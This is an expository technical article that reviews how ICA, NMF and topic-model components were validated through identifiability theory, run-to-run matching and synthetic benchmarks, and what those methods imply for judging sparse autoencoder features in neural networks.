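# How ICA, NMF and topic-model components were validated, and what carries over to dictionary features in neural networks

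## What the methods compute and what validation has to show

Independent component analysis (ICA), non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) and topic models are statistical methods that split data into components nobody labelled in advance. Neuroscientists use ICA to separate overlapping signals in recordings of brain activity, geneticists use NMF to look for groups of genes that act together, and people who work with large text collections use topic models to sort documents by theme. All three methods return components for almost any data, even noise, so over some three decades each field has had to work out how to tell trustworthy components from artefacts of the algorithm.

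More recently, researchers have begun to do the same kind of splitting on activations, the long lists of numbers that a neural network computes internally from its input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rebuilds those activations from a few components at a time, drawn from a large set called a dictionary. Researchers call these components features, and the doubts about them are largely the same as the earlier doubts about ICA sources and topics.

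### The shared form

Put the data in a matrix X with one column per observation. An observation may be one instant of a brain recording, one tissue sample, one document's word counts, or a network's activations at one word. Each method then looks for two smaller or simpler matrices whose product comes close to X:

X ≈ DZ

The columns of D are the components. The columns of Z hold their activations, or how strongly each component is present in each observation. Each observation x is thus a weighted sum z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … of components. *Archetypal SAEs* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) formulates NMF, SAEs, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering as this same problem under different constraints.

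For any invertible matrix M, the product of DM and M⁻¹Z equals DZ, so infinitely many sets of components fit the data equally well. Each method adds constraints that give a reason to prefer one set over the others.

ICA adds the assumption that the components are statistically independent. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) introduces it with a room where two people speak at once and two microphones each record a different mix of the voices. The recordings are x = As, where s holds the original signals and A the unknown mixing weights. Independence means that the value of one signal gives no information about the value of another, or p(s₁, s₂) = p(s₁)p(s₂). By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent signals is usually closer to Gaussian than the signals themselves are, so the algorithm looks for the weighted combination of recordings that is least Gaussian.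 That combination is one speaker's voice. The method fails if two or more of the signals are Gaussian. The basic model has exactly as many components as recordings, so once A is estimated, its inverse gives the activations s directly.

NMF requires every entry of D and Z to be zero or positive, so the data can't contain negative values. Pixel brightness and word counts meet this condition. Because of the constraint, components can't cancel each other out. On photographs of faces, NMF tends to yield parts such as noses and mouths, while PCA, which allows subtraction, yields components that resemble whole faces. NMF also doesn't assume that components are independent, which is an advantage when the parts of an object usually occur together.

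A topic model describes how a document could have been generated. The best known is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), introduced in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003). A topic is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. For each document, the model draws topic proportions θ from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over proportions that sum to one. For each word position, it draws a topic according to θ and then a word from that topic. Fitting the model means inferring the topics and their proportions from the observed words. A document's expected word frequencies are the topics' distributions weighted by θ, which is DZ again, and a document can belong to several topics at once. The analyst chooses the number of topics. In a footnote, Blei, Ng and Jordan make "no epistemological claims" about topics beyond their use in representing distributions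 over words, though many later users have wanted more from topic models.

### Sparse autoencoders

Trying to understand a neural network one neuron at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more distinct things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own direction in activation space, that is, its own combination of neurons. These directions cannot all be at right angles, so they interfere with one another, and the arrangement is useful only if few of them are active at a time.

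If that is right, the sensible constraints on D and Z are that D should be overcomplete (more components than the data has dimensions) and Z should be sparse (mostly zeros). An SAE imposes both. Its encoder computes activations from x, and its decoder rebuilds x from them:

f(x) = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + D f(x)

Here E is the encoder's weight matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts all of these, and D, to make the following loss small on average:

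L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes most activations to zero, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. A TopK SAE drops the L1 penalty and keeps only the k largest activations for each input. In both designs, a dictionary feature consists of a direction (a column of D) and the encoder's rule for when the feature is active.

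Bricken and colleagues (2023) applied this to a layer of 512 neurons, training dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) reported that SAE features were on average more interpretable than single neurons or the components of other matrix decompositions. They scored interpretability automatically by how well a language model, given an explanation of a feature, predicted where the feature was active.

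### How close the kinship is

Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, argue formally that SAEs belong to the same family as LDA. They define a continuous relative of LDA that could have generated embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network produces for a whole document or image. In this model, an embedding is a sum of many contributions plus Gaussian noise. For each contribution, the model draws a topic from the document's mixture, as LDA does, but instead of a word it then draws a strength and a direction close to that topic's own direction.

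If the contributions become very many and very small, all contributions from one topic point the same way, and the topics' total strengths are independent of each other, the embedding reduces to x = sWθ plus noise. Here W holds the topic directions, θ holds the topic proportions, and s is the overall strength. Substituting a for sθ gives Wa, the decoder of an SAE. Finding the most probable a given x then means minimizing a loss with two terms. The Gaussian noise gives a squared reconstruction error, and an exponential prior on s gives a penalty proportional to s. Since the proportions in θ sum to one, s is the sum of the entries of a, so this is the SAE loss with its L1 penalty.

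Girrbach and Akata conclude that features are themes which combine to explain an embedding, and that one should not expect to steer a model with single features. The algebra doesn't fully support this conclusion, because it shows what the loss would estimate if embeddings had arisen in this way, but not that they did. The derivation is also loose in one step. A parameter κ controls how much total contribution accumulates, and the simplification to sWθ needs κ to be large, but the plain L1 penalty appears only when κ equals 1. Still, the resemblance is close enough that the topic-model literature is an obvious place to look for tests of SAE features.

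Some differences affect how well those tests carry over, and the most obvious is size. Girrbach and Akata's own SAEs have 3,072 features, which they had to merge into 50 to 500 topics before they could meaningfully compare them with ordinary topic models. A person can read through 50 topics in an afternoon, but nobody reads through a dictionary of 131,072 features. An overcomplete dictionary also makes the activations harder to determine, because one has to infer a long vector from a shorter one, which is possible only if one assumes the long vector is sparse.

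In LDA or NMF, finding the activations for a new observation means solving a new fitting problem with the components held fixed. An SAE instead computes them in a single pass through an encoder, whose weights are learned once for all inputs. A survey of 138 SAE studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, notes that the encoder's activations can therefore differ from the best sparse code for a given input. Bricken and colleagues chose this weaker procedure partly because a stronger one might recover features from the activations that the network itself cannot use. The encoder also gives each feature a second vector, which detects the feature and need not resemble its direction in D. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean cosine similarity of 0.57 between the two, where 1 would mean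 the same direction and 0 a right angle. Two features can therefore have matching directions in D but be active on different inputs.

AI researchers' greatest advantage over neuroscientists and text analysts is their access to the system they study. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers can record every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input. A neuroscientist with an hour of scalp recordings has no comparable access, and a researcher modelling a newspaper archive cannot rerun the events it covers.

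### Matching two sets of components

Much of validation consists of comparing one set of components with another, either from a second run or from a known answer. The comparison has to ignore meaningless differences. Doubling a component and halving its activations leaves their product unchanged, and so does swapping two columns of D along with the corresponding rows of Z. Hyvärinen and Oja note that in ICA a component and its activations can also change sign together. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore treat two dictionaries as equivalent if one can be turned into the other by reordering its columns and rescaling them, including by negative factors.

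Conventions remove part of this freedom. ICA users commonly fix each component's variance at one, and a topic's word probabilities sum to one by definition. Standard SAE training holds the columns of D at unit length, and the sign of each feature's direction is fixed because activations cannot be negative. The order of components remains arbitrary in all of these methods, so feature 17 in one run need not correspond to feature 17 in the next.

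So researchers pair the components up before they compare them. They compute the cosine similarity of every component in the first set with every component in the second, and then look for the one-to-one pairing with the largest total. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possible order, in time that grows with the cube of the number of components. For dictionaries of 65,536 features Song and colleagues needed a few hours per comparison. The average absolute similarity of the pairs is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), a measure they took over from ICA and dictionary learning:

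MCC(A, B) = (1/n) · max over pairings of Σ |⟨aᵢ, bⱼ⟩| / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖bⱼ‖)

The sum runs over the n pairs (i, j) of a pairing. Taking the best pairing removes the effect of order, dividing by the lengths removes the effect of scale, and taking the absolute value removes the effect of sign.

Suppose two runs yield three components each, with these absolute cosine similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
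| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Pairing the components in their listed order gives 0.95 + 0.60 + 0.50 = 2.05. The best of the six possible pairings matches A1 with B1, A2 with B3 and A3 with B2, which gives 0.95 + 0.75 + 0.65 = 2.35. Dividing this total by three gives an MCC of 0.78.

A common alternative is to count the pairs that pass a threshold, often 0.7. Here A3 and B2 fall short at 0.65, so only two of the three components count as shared. Three pairs at 0.78 each would have produced the same MCC, but all of them would have passed. Unlike a count, an average gives partial credit to pairs below the threshold. Song and colleagues report an MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs, while Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found only 30% of features shared in a large SAE. These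 figures come from different measures as well as different models, so they can't be compared directly. Paulo and Belrose also count a feature as shared only if it has the same partner when matched by encoder vectors as by decoder vectors, with a similarity of at least 0.7 on both.

The threshold matters because the Hungarian algorithm matches every component, however poor the match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) formally makes the point that the encoder and decoder can agree on a feature's counterpart while both similarities stay low.

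Some researchers skip the one-to-one rule and take each component's nearest neighbour in the other set. This changes nothing in the table. But if the similarity of A3 and B2 were 0.45, A2 and A3 would both have B3 as their nearest neighbour, and the average would be 0.73, compared with 0.72 for one-to-one matching. The choice seems to matter little with real dictionaries. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) obtained almost the same matched features either way, with an overlap of 0.978, where 1 means identical.

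### Three claims

A component may be called valid because it is reproducible, meaning that it returns when the method runs again with another seed (the number that fixes the random starting point), another sample or another setting. It may also be called valid because it is interpretable, meaning that people can say what its top words, or the inputs that activate it, have in common. Or it may be called valid because it corresponds to something real in the system behind the data, such as a source in the brain, a biological process, or a variable that a network uses in its computation. Researchers have tested these claims with uniqueness proofs, synthetic data with known components, repeated runs and resampling, human judges, automated scores, null baselines, changes to the number of components and the preprocessing, comparison with independent measurements, and interventions.

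Bricken and colleagues give a case in which all three claims have support. One of their features is active on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the places where the feature is active and 98% of those where it is strongly active, so the label fits. An SAE on a second network, trained on the same corpus with a different random seed, yielded a feature whose activations correlate with the first one's at 0.91. Setting the feature to zero made the network worse at predicting Arabic characters. SAE training does not use such effects on the network's output, so they are separate evidence that the feature reflects more than a pattern in the text. Bricken and colleagues say they picked this feature because it was easy to analyse, and the network had only one layer. They are agnostic about whether networks really consist of features or features are a convenient description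 after the fact.

A feature can have a convincing explanation and still fail to recur in a second run. Paulo and Belrose describe a feature for articles and other common words in legal language whose explanation scored 0.91 out of 1, yet its best match in a second run had a similarity of only 0.27 and a quite different explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features which rarely reappear individually still together span much the same region of activation space from run to run, so a feature that fails to recur is not necessarily noise.

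Close matching does not prove that a feature has a causal role either. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that among features counted as recovered by correlation, 9% had no causal effect in an excellent SAE and up to 77% had none in a degraded one, even where the match was almost perfect. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore ask for separate tests of whether a method recovers a known structure, whether a description of a feature predicts its behaviour, and whether the model uses the feature. They also ask whether the feature is useful in practice, since it can help control a model even when the explanation of its mechanism is wrong.

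Good reconstruction, the result SAE papers report most routinely, does not establish any of this. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from the language model Gemma-2-2B with SAEs trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data had only modestly worse reconstruction, but in one of the designs tested, just 2% of their features had a strict match in the 500-million-token run.

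## Theory: when a decomposition has only one answer

Several sets of components may satisfy a method's constraints equally well. Two runs can then disagree without either being wrong, and more data will not resolve the disagreement. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions allow only one set of components, apart from differences in order, sign and scale. Mathematicians have proved identifiability for ICA, NMF, topic models and sparse dictionaries, in each case under conditions that real data may not meet.

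### ICA: at most one Gaussian signal

*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) gave the basic result for ICA. If the original signals s are independent and at most one is Gaussian, the recordings x = As determine the mixing matrix A up to the order and scale of its columns.

Two Gaussian signals show why the exception is needed. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent, with mean zero and variance one. Their joint density is

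p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so a scatter plot of the two signals is a round cloud. Now rotate the cloud by any angle θ:

u = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ

v = −s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ

Since u² + v² = s₁² + s₂², the joint density has the same form in u and v as in s₁ and s₂, so u and v are also independent Gaussian signals. If R is the rotation that takes s to (u, v), the recordings equal both As and (AR⁻¹)(Rs), and both versions satisfy every assumption of the model. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti point out in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) that factor analysis, an older method that assumes Gaussian variables, has always had this problem.

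Two independent signals spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square instead of a round cloud. Rotating the square by 45 degrees makes the new coordinates u and v dependent, because v must be 0 when u is at its maximum of √2 but can be anything from −√2 to √2 when u is 0. Only quarter turns and reflections that map the square onto itself preserve independence, and they only swap the signals or flip their signs.

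According to *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation*, Comon's proof rests on the Darmois–Skitovitch theorem: if two weighted sums of independent signals are themselves independent, every signal that contributes to both sums is Gaussian. Once all signals have variance one, any other solution is a rotation or reflection of the true one. If it does more than reorder signals and flip signs, two of its signals must contain the same original signal. They must also share a second original signal, because otherwise they would be correlated. By the theorem, both shared signals would have to be Gaussian, which is why the solution is still unique, up to order and sign, with one Gaussian signal but not with two.

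All of this assumes that the recordings are weighted sums. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing can be any function. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes a construction from their 1999 paper: for any two variables x₁ and x₂, one can build a function g(x₁, x₂) that is independent of x₁. If x₁ is height and x₂ is weight, g can be a person's weight percentile among people of the same height. These percentiles are evenly spread at every height, so height and g are independent and form one solution. Weight and a person's height percentile among people of the same weight form another. Extra information, such as a class label for each observation or the order of observations in time, can make the answer unique again. An SAE's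 linear decoder avoids this problem only to the extent that the network actually adds up fixed directions.

### NMF and anchor words

NMF's ban on negative numbers is often too weak to single out one answer. Suppose one document uses word A twice and word B once, and a second document does the reverse. With words as rows, documents as columns and a semicolon between rows, the data are

X = [2 1; 1 2]

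One factorisation makes each word a topic of its own, with D = [1 0; 0 1] and Z = X, so both documents mix two topics. Another makes each document a topic, with D = X and Z = [1 0; 0 1], so neither document mixes anything. There is a continuum in between. D = [1 t; t 1] works for every t from 0 to ½, with

Z = [2 − t, 1 − 2t; 1 − 2t, 2 − t] / (1 − t²)

Donoho and Stodden (2003), in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, explain geometrically when NMF has only one answer. The components are the edges of a cone that must contain all the data and stay within the region where no coordinate is negative. If every data value is well above zero, there is room between the data and the boundary of that region, so one can tilt the cone's edges and still enclose every point. They conclude that the answer can be unique only if some data values are zero.

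This holds when there are as many components as data dimensions, but not in general. In *Theorems on Positive Data*, Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues (2008) give a six-by-six matrix with no zeros that has only one factorisation into three components, although the factors themselves contain zeros. When they made the components overlap more, a second factorisation appeared. They also prove that, when the number of components equals the rank of the data, the factorisation can be unique only if, for any two components, some observation contains the first without the second and some pixel or word belongs to the first without the second.

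Donoho and Stodden's sufficient conditions are stricter. They consider images composed of parts that can each take several positions. Every part in every position must have a pixel that nothing else lights up, a requirement they call separability, and the collection must include every combination of positions. They tested NMF on 256 images of a stick figure whose four limbs can each be in four positions. NMF recovered all 16 limb positions, but faint copies of the torso contaminated several of them because the torso is in every image.

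In topic models, separability means that every topic has an anchor word, which has positive probability in that topic only, as "shortstop" might in a topic about baseball. The expected frequency of "shortstop" in a document is then proportional to the document's share of baseball, and the expected frequencies of all non-anchor words are non-negative combinations of the anchors' frequencies. An algorithm can therefore find the anchors by looking for words whose frequencies are not such combinations of the others', and use them to recover the topics. Exact NMF is NP-hard in general, but takes polynomial time with anchors. Real documents are too short for their word counts to match expected frequencies closely, so topic-model versions count how often pairs of words occur together.

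Neither result fits SAEs well, so their uniqueness has to come from sparsity. An SAE's activations are non-negative, but its directions have entries of both signs. Donoho and Stodden show that non-negative coefficients alone never give a unique answer, because any cone around the data lies inside a larger one. An anchor in activation space would be a neuron to which only one feature contributes, and such neurons should be rare under superposition.

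### Sparse, overcomplete dictionaries

Suppose that each observation uses at most k of m components. The activations can be unique only if different activations always produce different observations. This is the spark condition on the dictionary D: if Df = Df′, and f and f′ each have at most k non-zero entries, then f = f′. Equivalently, any 2k columns of D are linearly independent. A dictionary with directions for "red", "square" and "red square" violates the condition at k = 2 if the third direction is the sum of the first two, because the third feature alone produces the same observation as the first two together at equal strength.

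Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that with suitable data the same spark condition also makes the dictionary unique. They showed that there is a set of k·C(m, k)² sparse activation vectors, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k components out of m, with the following property. If any dictionary of m components satisfies the spark condition, the data it produces from these vectors have only one k-sparse factorisation with m components.

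The proof works by counting. For each possible set of k components, the data include k·C(m, k) observations that use exactly that set. An alternative factorisation has only C(m, k) possible sets, so at least k of those observations must use the same set in it. Those k observations span a k-dimensional subspace, so the two factorisations share that subspace. Intersections of shared subspaces then isolate single components. For example, the plane spanned by components 1 and 2 meets the plane spanned by components 1 and 3 in the line along component 1.

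Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals*, extended the result to noisy data and showed that the error in the dictionary grows at most in proportion to the noise. Their version needs only m different combinations of components instead of all C(m, k), but it needs many observations of each. It also covers dictionaries that are somewhat too large. For example, if there are 16 true components, with three active at a time, a learned dictionary of 18 must contain at least 12 of the true ones, up to noise.

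The required numbers of observations grow quickly, as a small synthetic problem and a realistic SAE show:

| Guarantee | Sufficient observations | m = 16, k = 3 | m = 32,768, k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer, one set of activations for all dictionaries | k·C(m, k)² | 940,800 | about 10²²⁰ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, with noise | m(k − 1)·C(m, k) + m | 17,936 | about 10¹¹⁵ |
| Hillar and Sommer, random activations for one given dictionary | (k + 1)·C(m, k) | 2,240 | about 4 × 10¹¹⁰ |

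Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion sets of activations, which is only about 10¹⁰, and no SAE will ever come near the numbers in the last column.

These bounds are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary, so a unique answer may or may not exist below them. Their size is therefore not evidence that SAE features are arbitrary. The theorems show that an overcomplete dictionary can in principle have a unique answer, but they don't guarantee one for a trained SAE. Hillar and Sommer say that how far the bounds can be lowered is an open problem, and they mention experiments in which less data was enough. They also leave open whether training finds the unique solution when one exists.

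### The theorem applied to TopK SAEs

Song and colleagues use Hillar and Sommer's theorem to argue that two TopK SAEs trained on the same data can be forced to learn the same dictionary. They give three conditions:

1. Each input activates exactly k features. A TopK SAE does this by construction.
2. Reconstruction error is close to zero on data that include the activation vectors from the theorem, which they call the witness set.
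3. The SAE passes a round trip. If one takes any k-sparse vector f, decodes it to Df and feeds the result to the encoder, f comes back.

The round trip implies the spark condition. If two different codes f and f′ had the same decoding, the encoder would return the same output for each and could not recover both f and f′.

The proof uses an encoder that keeps the k activations of largest magnitude with their signs, but the TopK SAEs people usually train have no negative activations. The implication can fail for these SAEs. For example, a dictionary containing one direction and its opposite passes the round trip at k = 1, because every decoded vector activates the direction that produced it, yet the two directions are linearly dependent.

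The second condition is much harder to meet. Song and colleagues' synthetic test with m = 16 and k = 3 succeeded on 50,000 observations, far fewer than 940,800. But there are only 560 ways to choose three features out of 16, so each combination occurred about 89 times on average, and the bound for random activations requires only four. The test is therefore weak evidence about large SAEs, where almost none of the combinations occur. More text would not fully solve this, because for many sets of 32 features, no plausible text would activate them all.

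### Agreement between runs and recovery of true concepts

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, distinguish two meanings of identifiability. Structural identifiability means that a method recovers the true concepts that generated the data. Statistical identifiability means that independent runs on the same data distribution agree. Researchers can't measure structural identifiability on a real network, because the true concepts are unknown, but they can measure statistical identifiability by training two SAEs and comparing their features. Agreement is necessary for recovery, since two runs with different features cannot both be right, but it isn't sufficient. For example, PCA gives the same components on every run, but they are always at right angles, even when the true sources are not.

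Nelson and colleagues require agreement on the activations as well as on the directions, and they prove that agreement on the directions does not guarantee agreement on the activations. Their counterexample is a dictionary with four directions in one plane. Any point in the plane can be written as a combination of the first two directions or of the other two. Two encoders can therefore share this dictionary and reconstruct every input equally well while activating different features.

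To rule this out, they adapt a condition from signal processing called the restricted isometry property. It requires that for some δ below 1 and every sparse z,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

In other words, features that are active together must be close to perpendicular. Nobody can check this for every possible combination, so Nelson and colleagues require it only for the union of the features active on any two inputs that occur. They prove that two SAEs have nearly the same feature directions and activations if both satisfy this condition, reconstruct every input closely enough, and use their features in sufficiently varied combinations. The mismatch shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. As in Hillar and Sommer's proof, they first match subspaces and then intersect them.

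After the paper was accepted, the authors formalised the argument in the proof language Lean, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and found that one assumption was too weak. They replaced it with the requirement that the activations for each observed set of active features fill a region of positive volume. The repaired proof divides that region among all the sets the second SAE could use. The SAEs in their experiments have 4,096 features with 40 active at a time, which allows about 3 × 10⁹⁶ such sets, and the proof's constants then require a reconstruction error below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰. On language-model activations scaled to length one, the measured squared errors were 0.148 to 0.179. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect well-separated features to help, but it guarantees nothing about these SAEs.

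The experiments add three changes to a TopK SAE in sequence. The first allows negative activations, so that one feature can replace a pair of opposite features. Earlier researchers had often found such pairs in trained SAEs. The second adds a penalty on overlap between features that are active together. The third replaces the single-pass encoder with one that refines its output in five steps.

On synthetic data with 4,096 true directions, the MCC between runs rose from 0.606 for the plain TopK SAE to 0.999 with all three changes. The comparison is hard on the plain SAE, because the true activations were often negative and it cannot represent negative values. Results on the language model Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2 were less tidy. In the table, "similarity" is again the MCC, and "overlap" is the number of features active in both runs on the same input, divided by the number active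 in either:

| SAE | Pythia similarity | Pythia overlap | DINOv2 similarity | DINOv2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| With negative activations | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| With overlap penalty added | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| With five-step encoder added | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that about 23 of the 40 active features are the same in both runs, even though the directions match fairly well on average. This supports the claim that activations must be measured separately. The results give less support to the theory's account of how to improve agreement. On Pythia, most of the gain came from negative activations, and the penalty motivated by the theorem reduced the overlap, though it helped on DINOv2. The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error on both models but the worst agreement. Nelson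 and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions, which no uniqueness theorem rules out.

### What one can check on a model's activations

Reconstruction error is easy to measure, and on real activations it is not close to zero. Researchers can test the round trip on a random sample of sparse vectors, though not on all of them, and can count how often features occur together. If two features are always active on the same inputs, the data can't determine where one ends and the other begins, as with the stick figure's limbs and torso. For ICA, researchers can test whether the estimated signals look Gaussian and whether they still depend on each other.

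Checking the spark condition is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for a large dictionary. A search may find a violation but cannot rule one out. The overlap that Nelson and colleagues measure cannot replace this check, because it is an average over 80 features at a time. One exact linear dependence among 80 features can raise that average by as little as about 0.013, which is small compared with their values on Pythia, 0.114 to 0.183.

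Other assumptions concern the process that produced the activations, and checks on the SAE don't help test them. A TopK SAE with k = 32 has 32 active features on every input because its designer chose that number, regardless of how many the network uses. The true number of features is also unknown. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they can't directly verify from finite data that the witness set is present. They treat high agreement on real activations as evidence of approximate consistency, without a formal guarantee.

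Garfinkle and Hillar offer a partial way around this. If a learned dictionary and its activations meet the theorem's conditions, every other equally sparse and accurate factorisation of the same size must match it up to noise. This can be checked without knowing the true components. For a large SAE, the check would require both the spark condition and the impossibly large number of observations. Even if the check succeeded, the features might not be separate variables in the network. Nelson and colleagues picture SAEs as covering a curved surface of activations with flat patches, and these patches could be unique even if the surface functions as a single variable in the network.

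## Tests on data whose true components are known

Researchers who build a dataset by mixing known components can run a method on it and check whether the method recovers those components. To do this, they need a score for how close the method's output is to the true components.

### Scoring a separation

In ICA, let A be the true mixing matrix and W the matrix that the algorithm uses to unmix the recordings. Their product P = WA shows how much of each true signal ends up in each estimated one. After a perfect separation, P has exactly one non-zero entry in every row and every column. The Amari index measures how far P is from this form. For n signals it is

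[Σᵢ (Σⱼ |pᵢⱼ| / maxₖ |pᵢₖ| − 1) + Σⱼ (Σᵢ |pᵢⱼ| / maxₖ |pₖⱼ| − 1)] / (2n(n − 1))

The index is 0 for a perfect separation and 1 if every estimate contains all signals equally. It is 0.1 for P = [1 0.1; 0.1 1], where a tenth of each signal leaks into the other estimate. *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence* (Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues, 2013) treats values below 0.1 as good.

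The index doesn't suit SAEs because the directions in an overcomplete dictionary overlap, so P would have many extra non-zero entries even if every direction were correct. SAE researchers instead compare the directions themselves and report the MCC.

Audio researchers care more about the separated signals than about the matrix. Vincent, Gribonval and Févotte introduced a set of scores for such signals in 2006, and *30+ Years of Source Separation Research* (2025) describes the accompanying toolbox, BSS Eval, as widely used. BSS Eval splits each estimated signal into a part that comes from the true source, a part that comes from the other sources (interference) and a part that comes from none of them (artefacts):

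ŝ = s_target + e_interf + e_artif

The scores are ratios of energies in decibels, where 10 dB is a factor of ten:

SDR = 10 log₁₀ (‖s_target‖² / ‖e_interf + e_artif‖²)

SIR = 10 log₁₀ (‖s_target‖² / ‖e_interf‖²)

SAR = 10 log₁₀ (‖s_target + e_interf‖² / ‖e_artif‖²)

SDR, the signal-to-distortion ratio, covers the total error, while SIR and SAR cover interference and artefacts.

These scores depend on which altered versions of a source still count as that source. BSS Eval's most used function allows any fixed filter with 512 coefficients to be applied to the true source before the comparison, so that room acoustics do not count as errors. Le Roux, Wisdom and colleagues (2018), in *SDR – Half-baked or Well Done?*, showed that this allows far too much distortion. They optimised a filter to ruin a clean recording of a man speaking, leaving only a couple of narrow frequency bands. BSS Eval still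 gave the result 11.6 dB, because it could apply a similar filter to the original. Their own scale-invariant score, SI-SDR, allows only a change of volume and gave −4.7 dB. They also criticise SAR because its numerator includes interference, so the score can rise when an estimate contains more of it.

Hundreds of papers had relied on BSS Eval, often to support claims of improvements of 0.1 dB. The flaw seems to have affected comparisons between ordinary systems less. Le Roux and colleagues list both scores for seven speech separation systems. The scores differ by 0.3 to 0.5 dB, but the systems rank in the same order on both. *Music Demixing Challenge 2021* (2021) still used a plain energy ratio for its ranking, partly because in BSS Eval's fourth version the score of one source depends on the others.

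These audio scores are closely related to the MCC. Scheibler (2021), in *SDR — Medium Rare with Fast Computations*, proved that the BSS Eval scores depend only on the squared cosines of two angles. For SI-SDR a single angle is enough. If c is the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true signal, then

SI-SDR = 10 log₁₀ (c² / (1 − c²))

Applying this formula to feature directions converts a similarity of 0.97 to 12 dB, and the threshold of 0.7 that many SAE studies use to −0.2 dB. A feature that barely passes that threshold contains slightly more error than target, which is a poor result by the standards of audio separation.

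### Muscle recordings and brain scans

Physiologists have used matrix factorisation to test the idea that the nervous system controls muscles in fixed groups, called synergies. *Matrix Factorization Algorithms for the Identification of Muscle Synergies* (Tresch, Cheung and d'Avella, 2006) compared several algorithms on simulated muscle activity with known synergies. PCA did worst. Factor analysis, ICA and NMF were roughly equal overall, but ICA did less well when the activations of different synergies were correlated or when the noise grew with the signal. On real recordings, the algorithms that did best in the simulations found very similar synergies. Tresch and colleagues concluded that the synergies reflect how muscle activity is organised and are not artefacts of one algorithm.

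Using both simulated and real data makes this argument stronger than either would alone. But all the algorithms assume that muscle activity is a weighted sum of a few fixed patterns, so their agreement can't test that assumption. *Evaluation of matrix factorisation approaches for muscle synergy extraction*, a later comparison on synthetic data, found that NMF performed best when there were more recording channels than synergies. An SAE instead has more features than dimensions.

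Simulations can be hard to interpret, as a dispute about brain scans shows. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small volumes of the brain, and ICA splits the scans into maps of regions that are active together. In *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) argued that the two most used algorithms, Infomax and FastICA, succeed because these maps are sparse, and that independence matters little.

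Daubechies and colleagues simulated a brain as a square of 100 by 100 pixels with two components, each active in one rectangle. They could make the components independent or dependent by shifting a rectangle. For example, if the rectangles cover 15% and 20% of the square, the components are independent when the rectangles overlap in 3% of it. Both ICA algorithms failed on such a pair, but succeeded after the researchers moved the rectangles apart, which made the components dependent. When the rectangles covered only 4% and 5% of the square, the algorithms succeeded at every overlap.

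Daubechies and colleagues then tried a similar test on three people, who watched two flashing checkerboard wedges in the scanner. They got the true maps from separate scans that showed one wedge at a time. The algorithms did little or no better when the two maps overlapped by an amount that should have made them independent. The algorithms generally did better when the analysis covered more of the brain, which made the active regions a smaller share of the area analyzed.

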